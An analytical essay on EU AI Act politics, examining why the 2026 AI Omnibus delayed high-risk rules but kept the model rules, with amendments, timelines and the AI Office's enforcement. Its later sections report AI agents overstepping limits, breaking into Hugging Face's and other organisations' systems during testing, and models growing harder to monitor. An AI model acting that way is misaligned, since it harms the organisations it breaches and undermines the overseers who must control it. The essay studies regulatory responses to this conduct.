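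The Commission could use this power to bring the start forward from the latest dates in the draft, but not to push it back beyond them. For Annex III systems, a decision would have mattered only if made before 2 June 2027, six months ahead of the latest date. If the Commission had waited for the standards and declared them ready at the end of March 2027, the duties would have begun about two months early. If it had relied on guidelines alone and decided as soon as the Omnibus took effect, they could have begun about ten months early.

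Because this mechanism also fits the official explanation, it is only weak evidence that the Commission wanted power for its own sake.

Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's mechanism with fixed dates. The Council's working text already included them by February 2026. In replies to that month's consultation, collected by the Council of the EU, Denmark welcomed "definitive deadlines" and Ireland called predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. On 18 March, Parliament's committees backed fixed dates by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that the committees considered the Commission's mechanism too uncertain. Parliament and the Council were concerned about planning and did not object out of distrust of the Commission, but the change still removed its discretion over the delayed rules.

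### The delay covered the AI Office's own systems

The strongest evidence against the self-interest view is that the Commission proposed to delay rules that it wanted to enforce itself. Under the draft, the AI Office would supervise a model developer's own tool for screening job applicants, for example, but the high-risk duties on that tool would start as late as those on a similar tool supervised by a national authority. If the Commission had been protecting the rules it enforced, it could have kept the original date for the systems its AI Office would supervise.

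The Commission may have wanted time to hire staff, since it planned a start-up period from 2026 to 2027. But a lack of readiness better explains its treatment of these systems, because their providers also lacked harmonised standards, regardless of who supervised them.

The Commission's earlier behaviour also counts against this view. When Regnier refused a pause in July 2025, he defended the deadlines for both sets of rules, including the high-risk rules, which national authorities would mostly enforce. If the Commission had cared mainly about the AI Office, it could have offered to delay the high-risk rules then, in response to the chief executives' letter.

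### What Parliament and the Council did with Article 75

Parliament and the Council agreed to most of the transfer and enlarged it in one respect. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends the AI Office's supervision to systems built on a model that another company in the same corporate group developed. Under the draft's wording, a group might have avoided the AI Office by having one subsidiary train the model and another build the chatbot.

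They also added exceptions. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) lists law enforcement, border management, judicial authorities and financial institutions as areas where national authorities stay in charge, and the law also includes critical infrastructure. Some of these exceptions take little away from the AI Office. For example, a bank's own system would have come under the AI Office on this ground only if the bank had also developed the general-purpose model underneath it, which few banks do. The exceptions also do not apply to AI inside very large platforms.

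Lawmakers were more careful about how the AI Office would use its authority. The draft would have let the Commission define the office's enforcement powers in its own later act. Parliament and the Council instead wrote those powers into the law, along with the rights of companies under investigation. The AI Office can inspect business premises, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties. Fines go to the EU's general budget, but the office can charge companies that break the rules for the cost of handling their cases.

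The draft also let the Commission either test certain high-risk systems itself before they went on sale or delegate the tests to outside assessment bodies. The final law requires the Commission to delegate the tests.

Other regulators worried about losing authority. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection bodies, asked lawmakers to make sure that the AI Office's role did not overlap with the EDPS's supervision of AI in EU institutions. They also warned that national authorities might be unable to step in if the AI Office failed to act, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The final law partly addresses the second concern by letting a national authority that suspects a breach ask the AI Office to assess it. The office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. The national authority still cannot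 take over the case.

The new arrangement applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. That gave the AI Office authority over these systems 16 months before the Annex III duties begin. Until then, it can enforce other parts of the Act against them, such as the bans and the transparency rules.

Parliament and the Council also required the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure, so it is hard to argue that the Commission forced the office's expansion on reluctant governments. The governments kept control of sensitive areas and limited the Commission's discretion, but they wanted the AI Office to take on the added work.

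### After the draft left the Commission

The Commission's self-interest may help explain why its draft left the model duties unchanged. It does much less to explain why Parliament and the Council did not add a pause over the following seven months. They had no jobs at stake in the AI Office, and they overruled the Commission on other points, replacing the movable start date and restoring a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to abolish.

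The unanimity rule gave the Commission some influence at this stage too. If it had opposed a pause in the model rules, a single government that agreed with it could have stopped the Council from adding one, at least early in the procedure. But the Commission sometimes gave way, as it did in the dispute over machinery, and there is no sign that it ever faced similar pressure over the model rules.

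Article 75 may have given Parliament and the Council their own reason to keep the model rules. In recital 31, they connected the AI Office's authority over systems with its existing authority over models and said they wanted more coherent supervision. They gave the office responsibility for hundreds of systems partly because it understood the underlying models, so suspending its work on those models would have made its new job harder. This is an inference from the structure of the law, but it would explain why governments with no interest in the AI Office's size still wanted its work on models to continue.

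## The view that lawmakers feared the most capable models

Politicians may also have kept the systemic-risk rules on schedule because they believed the risk was real and growing. A biased CV-sorting tool harms the people who apply through it, but a model that helps someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon could harm millions of people at once. On this view, enough lawmakers worried about that danger that they accepted a delay for hiring software but not for the most advanced models.

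The original AI Act gives this view some support. In recital 110, lawmakers in 2024 listed dangers including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and models that copy themselves. In May 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, rather than around 2050 as people had once thought. Anyone who shared that expectation had a good reason to keep safety rules for the most advanced models.

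The amendments are better evidence than the recital or von der Leyen's remarks of what politicians wanted in 2026, when they could have changed the model rules. The recital was two years old when the Omnibus became law, and von der Leyen was speaking at a conference on the EU budget.

### Who tried to change the model rules

In February 2026 members of Parliament's two lead committees tabled 426 amendments, numbered 25 to 450, but none to Articles 51 to 55, the articles that determine which models pose a systemic risk and what developers must do. The European Parliament listed the amendments in the order of the Act's articles, and the list goes directly from Article 50, on labelling AI-generated content, to Article 56, on codes of practice.

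Some members tried to change how the model rules work in practice, or proposed new duties for companies that offer generative AI:

| Who proposed it | Proposal | Result in Parliament's March position |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | Make the Commission request standards for the model duties by 2 July 2027, and write common specifications by the same date if the standards fell short | Not included |
| Piotr Müller and Assita Kanko, of the conservative ECR group | Abolish the Commission's power to write common specifications, for models as well as high-risk systems | Not included |
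| Six German members of the centre-right EPP | Keep the Commission's power to extend the code of practice to the whole industry | Not included |
| Five members of the far-right Patriots for Europe | Let the AI Board, which represents national governments, judge the code instead of the Commission | Not included |
| Socialists and Democrats | Make the Commission consult other authorities when it judges the code | Partly included |
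| Socialists and Democrats | Make providers of generative AI prevent sexual deepfakes and help with serious violent crime | Replaced by a ban covering only sexual images |

The Greens' proposals would have given developers firmer rules. The six Germans wanted the Commission to keep a power it was giving up. They argued that without this power, companies would face more legal uncertainty and higher costs, and they did not mention dangerous models.

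Members could also have targeted the model rules by amending a definition, the article on fines or the article on start dates. The European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus* summarises the amendments on dates and lists only ones about high-risk systems and labelling. The shortest delay members proposed for Annex III systems was four months, to 1 December 2026. Another amendment would have delayed only duties that depend on technical standards.

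That summary covers what mattered to makers of sports and outdoor goods, so it may leave something out. If a member proposed delaying fines for model developers, as Meta had asked in December, the proposal failed. The European Parliament's position of 26 March contains no such delay and does not weaken Articles 51 to 55. Shortly before the vote on that position, the Patriots and the ECR tabled further amendments. ERTICO, a transport technology partnership, says these dealt with high-risk AI, particularly for start-ups and smaller firms.

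Where Parliament's position affected model developers, it mostly added to their duties. If another company built their model into a high-risk system, developers would have had to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give reasonable access for testing, and they could have been fined for failing to do so. Parliament also wanted lower maximum fines for mid-sized companies, but not for developers of models with systemic risk. It asked the AI Office to keep organised records of its communications with those developers.

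These proposals show some wariness of model developers, but the largest proposal, the duty to share information, had little to do with catastrophic risk. It would have helped a software firm prove that its hiring tool was compliant, and it would have applied to general-purpose models of any size.

Governments also examined the draft closely. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that they had produced 226 pages of comments and amendments by 11 February. But the Council's mandate did not change the duties for models. Neither institution had asked to delay those duties, so the negotiators had no disagreement to settle.

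### What the silence shows

Nobody tried to amend Articles 51 to 55. Procedure does not explain this, since members reopened several other articles that the Commission's draft had not touched, including the list of banned practices in Article 5 and the rules on standards in Article 40.

Some members were also hostile to EU supervision. In the European Parliament's *Amendementen 318* (2026), the Dutch version of the last batch of amendments, five members of the Patriots group proposed limiting the AI Office to non-binding recommendations about the AI systems it was due to supervise. None of the five proposed changing the duties of model developers.

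Fear of the most capable models could explain why even these members left the duties alone. But if that fear was widespread and growing, someone should have tried to strengthen the duties, for example by lowering the computing threshold or requiring outside testing. The Greens and the Socialists were the most likely to try, but they also proposed no change to Articles 51 to 55.

Lawmakers may have had tactical reasons for not proposing more duties. The Commission could not yet enforce the existing ones, so it was reasonable to see how they worked before adding to them. Reopening the chapter would also have given other members a chance to weaken it. Their not doing so is therefore consistent with fear of the models, but equally with satisfaction with the rules or a lack of interest.

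At least one leading negotiator had other priorities. Arba Kokalari, who was jointly in charge of the file, proposed that the AI Office and national authorities treat innovation and competitiveness as guiding principles. Parliament adopted a version for the AI Office that added the protection of fundamental rights. The model duties survived even though Kokalari wanted regulators to pay more attention to business, so lawmakers may have had reasons other than fear to leave them unchanged.

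Support for a well-staffed AI Office is slightly better evidence of concern about models. The Greens asked for staff with a thorough understanding of AI, including general-purpose AI. In the European Parliament's *Muudatusettepanekud 25–170* (2026), the Estonian version of the first batch of amendments, the Socialists also asked for enough staff and money. They said this would help the office coordinate regulators and ensure that the law meant the same thing across the EU. Parliament's position required permanent expert staff, but linked this requirement to the office's new powers over AI systems.

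### What politicians said worried them

During the negotiations, politicians mostly cited sexual deepfakes as examples of dangerous AI. Michael McNamara, the other member in charge of the file, said when he was appointed that the recent controversy over "nudification" tools showed the need to regulate AI development, according to Gript, an Irish news site.

In March 2025, the members who knew the model rules best had written to Virkkunen about a different concern, the risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The letter had seven signatories, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They did not complain about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control, because the draft code still required developers to assess those risks.

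Neither concern explains why the EU delayed the high-risk rules but not those for the most capable models. Protecting fundamental rights is also a main aim of the high-risk rules, so if worries about rights had determined the timetable, lawmakers should have been at least as reluctant to delay them. Fear of the most capable models would explain the dates only if lawmakers had been more worried about large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and there is little sign of that in the amendments or these statements.

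Lawmakers may still have had such fears without expressing them. The systemic-risk duties already existed, and nobody in Parliament was seriously threatening them, so a worried member had no need to defend them in a speech.

### The Grok scandal and the new ban

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok would edit photographs on request to undress the people in them. The images of women and children caused an international scandal. The Commission's draft of the Omnibus, published weeks earlier, did not ban such tools.

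Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* reports that Parliament's negotiators followed the Council's example and included a ban in their compromise of 11 March. A week later the committees approved it by a large majority. Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* presented the ban and the high-risk delay as the vote's two main results.

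Parliament's version banned companies from selling or using an AI system that makes realistic sexual images or videos of an identifiable person without consent. Companies were exempt if they had effective safety measures to prevent such images and kept guarding against misuse after launch. Any company offering a general-purpose chatbot that can make realistic images would therefore need safeguards, not just companies with apps built to undress people.

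A group of 13 Socialists, led by Brando Benifei, had proposed a broader rule that would have required providers of AI that generates images, audio or video to prevent outputs that give instructions or practical help for murder, terrorism and other serious violent crimes. Of all the proposals, this came closest to the dangers behind the systemic-risk rules. Parliament left out the part about violent crime and kept the part about sexual images.

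Parliament also said that the ban would not stop developers from building the ability to make such images. The ban regulated what companies released and how they protected it, whereas the systemic-risk rules apply to a model because of its capabilities.

Lawmakers' response to the scandal shows that they were willing to impose new duties on AI companies, including American ones, in a law meant to reduce burdens. They agreed on the principle in less than three months, although the details took longer. The Council of the EU (2026) still listed the ban among the political issues for the talks on 28 April, alongside Annex I and the AI Office's powers.

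Lawmakers' alarm over Grok led to amendments, public statements and the new ban in the Omnibus. Fear of the most capable models produced nothing similar. The comparison is imperfect because Grok had identifiable victims and exposed what lawmakers saw as a gap in the law, while the EU already had rules on systemic risk. Still, the contrast makes it harder to argue that fear of the most capable models was a major influence on these negotiations.

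### Mythos, Hugging Face and the order of events

Two later events made the dangers of advanced models much easier to imagine. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. In July OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both happened too late to explain the main decisions:

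| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its draft |
| Around New Year 2026 | The Grok scandal begins |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council's mandate is ready |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts the law |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
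| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine model developers |

By the time Anthropic announced Mythos, the Commission, Parliament and the Council had each decided not to delay the model rules, so the announcement could only have influenced the last month of negotiations and the final votes. It may have discouraged a late request for a pause, but there is no public sign that anyone was about to make one. Negotiators also did not strengthen Article 55 in response to Mythos. They had little time for another subject, with the August deadline approaching and the dispute over industrial products unresolved.

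The Grok scandal came at a better time to influence the law than Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. It broke after the Commission's draft but before Parliament and the Council had settled their positions, so both could add a ban without reopening a finished mandate. If Anthropic had announced Mythos in January, lawmakers might have proposed new duties for models as well.

Some evidence of danger emerged before the Commission published its proposal. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign. The proposal came six days later, which left little time for the report to influence a long legal text. The Commission could have cited earlier warnings about advanced AI as a reason to keep the model rules on schedule, but in its memorandum it noted only that those rules already applied.

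The Hugging Face intrusion cannot have influenced the Omnibus, because Parliament and the Council had already adopted it. At most, the intrusion helps explain why nobody reopened the question afterwards. Even without it, there was no time to pass another law before 2 August, since the Omnibus had taken eight months. After that date, anyone proposing a pause would have had to explain why the Commission should give up its new powers just after an AI developer's agents had broken into another company.

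## The view that less survived than the dates suggest

A sceptic could argue that the EU was less strict with model developers, and less lenient with makers of high-risk systems, than the timetable suggests. Developers had less need of a delay in 2026 because they had already obtained a good deal of relief, some in the original Act and some while the code of practice was still in draft. The high-risk rules were delayed but kept most of their content. If both points are right, there is less difference in treatment to explain.

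### Relief that developers already had

For the first year after the model duties took effect, the Commission could not investigate developers or fine them. It spent that year on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it gathered information from developers and pressed them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission describes these talks as its first tool of choice even after August 2026, and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). A lawyer whose firm represents model developers calls its supervision that year "very cooperative" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

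William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission also promised to treat companies that signed the code but fell short of it as acting "in good faith", and to help them instead of penalising them. The Commission gave up little by promising this, because it could not yet fine anyone.

Developers also got extra time for older models. Under Article 111 of the Act, models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including any on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. This extension quickly covers fewer of the best models, because developers keep replacing them and each new model must comply from its first day on sale. It is also less generous than the equivalent rule for high-risk systems, under which an old hiring tool, for example, can stay exempt for as long as its design does not change significantly.

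The year without enforcement mattered more, because for some developers it worked much like a postponement. Every developer has to publish a summary of its training data, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many had supplied only sketchy information or none. In August 2026 the Commission wrote formally to developers that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright.

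### What changed between drafts of the code

The experts who wrote the code loosened it before finishing it. In the third draft, from March 2025, they removed key performance indicators and gave developers more room to decide how to meet the code's aims, according to LexisNexis. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that technology trade groups still said "serious issues remain" and objected to "burdensome" risk assessments by outsiders.

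Critics saw the final text of July 2025 as a further retreat. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, compared all four versions for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They found "significant concessions", especially in the last few months, and cited the removal of whistleblower protection and of assessments of whether a company's safety measures were adequate.

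The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, differ as follows:

| Subject | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of safety commitments | 16 | 10 |
| Risks to fundamental rights, public health and similar | Developers may consider them | Developers must work out whether their model poses them on a systemic scale |
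| Staff who report risks to the authorities | A separate commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation is one example of a healthy risk culture |
| Checking that the company's safety framework is adequate | A separate commitment | Part of the commitment to keep the framework up to date, at least once a year |
| Evaluation by outside experts | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |

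The drop from 16 commitments to 10 exaggerates the change, because the drafters merged several of them. The adequacy assessments, for instance, remain under another heading. But the protection for whistleblowers did weaken. A signatory to the final code doesn't have to promise not to punish an employee who goes to the authorities, because it can point to other signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff surveys. The AI Office has since opened a secure channel for such employees, but it doesn't protect them from losing their jobs.

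The final text is stricter on fundamental rights than the draft. The members of Parliament who wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025 had objected to the draft on this point, and Torchio and Goodgeri welcome the change. The copyright chapter is more disputed. The law firm Freshfields, in *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judges that the final version "significantly raises the bar for compliance" compared with the third draft, while Torchio and Goodgeri object that key measures apply only to material gathered by web crawlers.

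The requirement for outside evaluation also survived, although the trade groups had singled it out. A signatory can avoid it only by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

In the third draft, the chairs wrote that they had refined the commitments in response to feedback "while maintaining the Code's Objectives". That description also fits most of the later changes, with whistleblowing the clearest exception.

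Torchio and Goodgeri make the more serious criticism that the final code leaves out the interim reports they wanted before a model's release. Developers need to give the AI Office a full report only when they release the model, so the office may learn about a dangerous capability too late to do much about it. Within a year, models still in testing had broken into other companies' systems.

The final stage of drafting the code also drew complaints. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that members of Parliament, including the German conservative Axel Voss, asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes when most developers had reportedly seen the full text. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, had earlier found that industry had privileged access to the drafting. Developers therefore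 had good opportunities to influence the code, but they did not get everything they wanted, since CCIA Europe still called the result overly prescriptive.

### Whether a delay weakens the high-risk rules

Sceptics also argue that the high-risk rules changed mainly in date. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group, partly agrees, even though it opposed the Omnibus. It writes in *AI Omnibus: deregulation at the expense of fundamental rights* (2026) that many of the worst proposals failed.

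The most important of these was the Commission's plan to abolish the duty to register systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk category. Parliament and the Council kept the duty, but providers no longer have to list the countries where the system is in use or their reasons for claiming the exemption. A journalist can still use the register to find out that a company exempted its hiring tool, but the entry won't include the company's reasons.

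Lawmakers also kept the duty on some deployers to assess how a system affects fundamental rights, although parts of industry wanted it removed. The Commission is preparing the form that those deployers will have to use from December 2027 and has invited comments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million will be able to meet some requirements in a simplified way, which the Commission had not yet defined when ECNL wrote in May. Apart from the removal of machinery from the regime, these are modest changes to a long list of duties.

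ECNL nevertheless calls the delay the most consequential change in the Omnibus. Duties that start in December 2027 will not help someone whom a biased hiring tool rejects that spring. ECNL also expects providers to rush non-compliant systems onto the market before the deadline to benefit from the exemption for older systems. For people judged by those systems, the 16-month delay could turn into several years.

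One answer is that the delay removed less protection than it seemed to. In August 2026 no standards were finished and few authorities were operating, so many providers would have complied poorly and few would have faced any consequences. Data protection and anti-discrimination law also still apply to hiring and credit decisions.

But the EU could have started the high-risk duties on time and postponed only the penalties, as it had done for models. Conscientious providers would have begun to comply, and the exemption for older systems would not have covered those released after the duties began in August 2026. Companies would have disliked following duties without standards, and some would have treated them as optional, as some developers did with the training-data summaries. But an unenforced duty is still more useful to the public than none. For example, Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified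 the EU under the AI Act after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

The sceptical view is therefore weaker for the high-risk rules. Makers of high-risk systems got a longer reprieve than model developers had. They have no duties in the meantime, and some of their products are permanently exempt.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Keeping the model rules on schedule would mean little if they had no force. On paper, the penalties are large. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

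Few staff are available to build a case. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July, or about three for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list. In June, Virkkunen had told a member of Parliament that more than 40 of the AI Office's 140-plus employees worked in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

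A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units have 71 people together and that about 40 more posts are expected during 2027, which would bring the total to roughly 110. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

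The small team moved fairly quickly. The detailed procedure for evaluating models and imposing fines took effect on 10 August 2026, and Mätzler says the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety, including how they stop people or AI from stealing a model and how much access they give outside evaluators.

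The Commission took a harder tone in September, after further reports about OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Regnier also mentioned recalling models as an option in extreme cases.

By October the inquiries covered the summer's two best-known incidents, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.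 It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined either company or found either in breach of the Act.

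An investigation would face a legal obstacle that the Omnibus did not remove. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Yet Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports the argument of Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, that the Act plainly does not cover testing. It also cites an unnamed Commission official, who accepts that the Commission will not police tests themselves but says the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers.

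If Scannell is right, the Commission may have no remedy under the model rules for the kind of accident that has alarmed it most. The rules also depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three think tanks and several researchers and politicians complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

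So far, the Commission has shown that it will use its power to ask questions and follow up when the answers are inadequate. A sceptic might have expected less after the cooperative first year, but these steps are much milder than a fine.

### Whether developers had got what they needed

Nobody negotiating the Omnibus could have known how the Commission would behave after August 2026. Developers deciding whether to campaign for a delay had to judge this from the text of the code, the lenient first year and the size of the AI Office.

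The code of practice did not end the industry's objections. After it was finished in July 2025, CCIA Europe criticized it, Google signed with reservations, and Meta refused to sign. In December, Meta asked for a pause in the model rules and two more years without fines, so it probably did not consider the rules harmless.

By the spring of 2026 public objections were much rarer. CCIA Europe did not mention the systemic-risk duties when it responded to the May deal. The concessions are a plausible reason. A developer that had signed the code knew what the AI Office expected, had spent a year discussing its practices without risking a fine, and could hope for lenient treatment afterwards. Some companies may instead have decided that they could not win.

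The earlier concessions make it less surprising that most developers did not push for a delay in 2026, but they do not explain why Meta, which did ask for one, did not get it.

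## Evidence that separates the explanations

Almost every explanation fits the EU's decision to delay the high-risk rules and keep the model rules on schedule, so that decision alone cannot show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires evidence that we would expect under one explanation but not the others, and this evidence comes mostly from smaller decisions made along the way.

### Two tests for an explanation

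Suppose someone considers it equally likely that a lack of readiness or a wish to bind American companies decided the timetable. Bayes' rule gives how far new evidence should change that person's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if readiness decided ÷ chance of the evidence if the wish decided)

If the two explanations start at even odds and the evidence is 90% likely under both, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the odds stay even. If the evidence is instead 80% likely if readiness is the explanation and 20% likely if the wish to bind American companies is, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of readiness. Nobody can measure these probabilities for a single political decision, so the numbers only illustrate the reasoning.

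Political scientists who study single cases use rougher versions of the same idea. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes several, two of which are useful here. In a hoop test, the researcher looks for something that must be true if the explanation is right. Failing counts heavily against the explanation, while passing only means it is still possible. In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were right. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it proves little, because people seldom leave such evidence behind.

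The code of practice could have protected the model rules only if it existed before the Commission finished drafting the delay. It did, by four months, so that explanation remains possible. A memo in which officials proposed keeping the rules because most developers are American would strongly support the view that Europe wanted to bind American companies, but no such memo is public.

An explanation that fails on a particular decision may still have influenced another.

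### The watermarking duty

The decision on Article 50(2) of the AI Act is the most useful for separating the explanations. That article requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them, a practice often called watermarking.

This labelling duty resembles the model rules. Many of the largest providers are American, the EU relied on a code of practice instead of standards, and the duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission could begin fining model developers. The main difference is that the labelling code was unfinished when lawmakers set the dates. We would expect lawmakers to have given providers more time if readiness mattered most, but not if they mainly wanted to bind American companies.

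Providers did get more time, though less than the Commission had proposed. William Fry's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* traces how the extension changed:

| Text | Deadline for systems already on the market | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Commission's draft | 2 February 2027 | Six months |
| Parliament's position | 2 November 2026 | Three months |
| Final law | 2 December 2026 | Four months |

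The European Commission reported that, in the consultation before the draft, businesses complained about the cost and technical difficulty of adding marks to systems they had already built. It did not estimate how much an extension would save them. CCIA Europe wanted a 12-month extension.

In comments the Council of the EU collected in February 2026, Poland objected to the six-month extension, calling it "a key red line" and its first priority. It argued that invisible marks help platforms, fact-checkers and regulators identify manipulated content, and that a delay was risky given the political situation and upcoming elections. This concern about manipulation would apply equally to a European image generator.

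Lawmakers postponed the watermarking duty even though it fell heavily on American companies and a member state insisted that it start on time. This is strong evidence against the view that they mainly wanted to bind those companies. A defender of that view could reply that Parliament and the Council shortened the extension. But they also gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply with the new ban on sexual deepfakes, even though the scandal over xAI's Grok had prompted the ban.

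The test is imperfect because Article 50(2) also applies to any European company that offers an image generator or a writing assistant. A politician who wanted to be strict with American companies might still have accepted the extension to help European ones.

The readiness explanation passes the test, but missing guidance was probably not the main reason for extending the labelling deadline. European Commission officials told member states on 15 December that they expected the labelling code to be ready before the duty applied (*AI Omnibus Q&A session*, 2025). In May, Linklaters still expected it by June. If the deadline had been extended because the code was unfinished, companies launching new systems would have needed extra time too. They got none. Systems launched on or after 2 August had to comply from that date, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green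 light* (2026).

In recital 38, the European Parliament and Council instead cited the time providers needed to adapt "without disrupting the market". A company designing a new image generator can build in the marks from the start, but one with an existing product has to change it while customers are using it. The extension addressed companies' need for time to change their products rather than a lack of guidance.

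The original Act had already given developers extra time for their older models, but it gave providers of existing generative systems no extra time to mark their output as AI-generated. The Omnibus added that time. This supports the sceptical view that model developers had less need of a delay in 2026.

Ordinary lobbying would also explain why companies that asked for 12 months got four, so the extension is not conclusive evidence for the readiness explanation.

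### A duty already in force

The AI literacy duty tests the argument that the EU left the model duties alone because they already applied. The EU weakened the literacy duty even though it had been in force six months longer than the model duties.

Parliament and the Council had added this duty while negotiating the original Act, so the Commission's impact assessment did not cover it. In the Commission's survey of AI Pact members, 20 of the 37 companies that answered the question said that uncertainty about the duty had caused them extra costs, even though they were already training their staff. In December the Commission also gave governments a legal reason, saying that the duty was vaguely worded yet companies could be fined for breaching it.

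The institutions disagreed about how to change the AI literacy duty. Like the Commission's proposal, the Council presidency's compromise text moved the general duty from companies to governments and the Commission, but it made clear that companies providing or using high-risk systems must still ensure appropriate training. Estonia objected that AI skills mattered for competitiveness, and suggested helping companies meet the duty instead of removing it. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament wanted companies to help improve their staff's AI literacy. The final law is close to Parliament's version and makes clear that companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

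The timing explanation is that the EU kept the model rules on schedule because they were already in force. If this means that the EU does not relax duties already in force, it is wrong, because the EU has relaxed some, though suspending the model rules would have been a bigger step.

The cost explanation fits this evidence better. Both sets of duties were in force, but the Commission estimated that more than 220,000 companies in the EU had to comply with the literacy duty. Far more European companies therefore stood to gain from weakening that duty than from weakening the other set.

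### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people harmed by AI win compensation. If a bank's software wrongly rejected a loan application, for example, a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about the system and, in some circumstances, presumed that the bank's fault had caused the decision. The applicant would not have had to prove every step of a process that only the bank could examine.

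The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

The contrast with the model rules fits two of the explanations. National courts would have applied the directive, so the Commission had no office of its own to protect, and there was no finished code that companies had signed and adapted to. The withdrawal counts somewhat against the explanation that the EU wanted to bind American companies, because lawsuits in European courts would have been another way to hold them responsible, although European companies would have faced the same lawsuits.

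But this is weak evidence for any explanation, because the two cases differ in too many other ways. The directive was still a proposal after more than two years, and the Commission could on its own withdraw it, whereas the model rules were already law and only Parliament and the Council could suspend them. The EU had also updated its general product liability law in 2024 to cover software, including AI, which reduced the need for a separate directive.

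### The explanations side by side

The table compares eight explanations with six decisions. "Predicted" means the explanation would lead one to expect the decision, "contrary" means it would lead one to expect the opposite, and "neutral" means it gives little reason to expect either.

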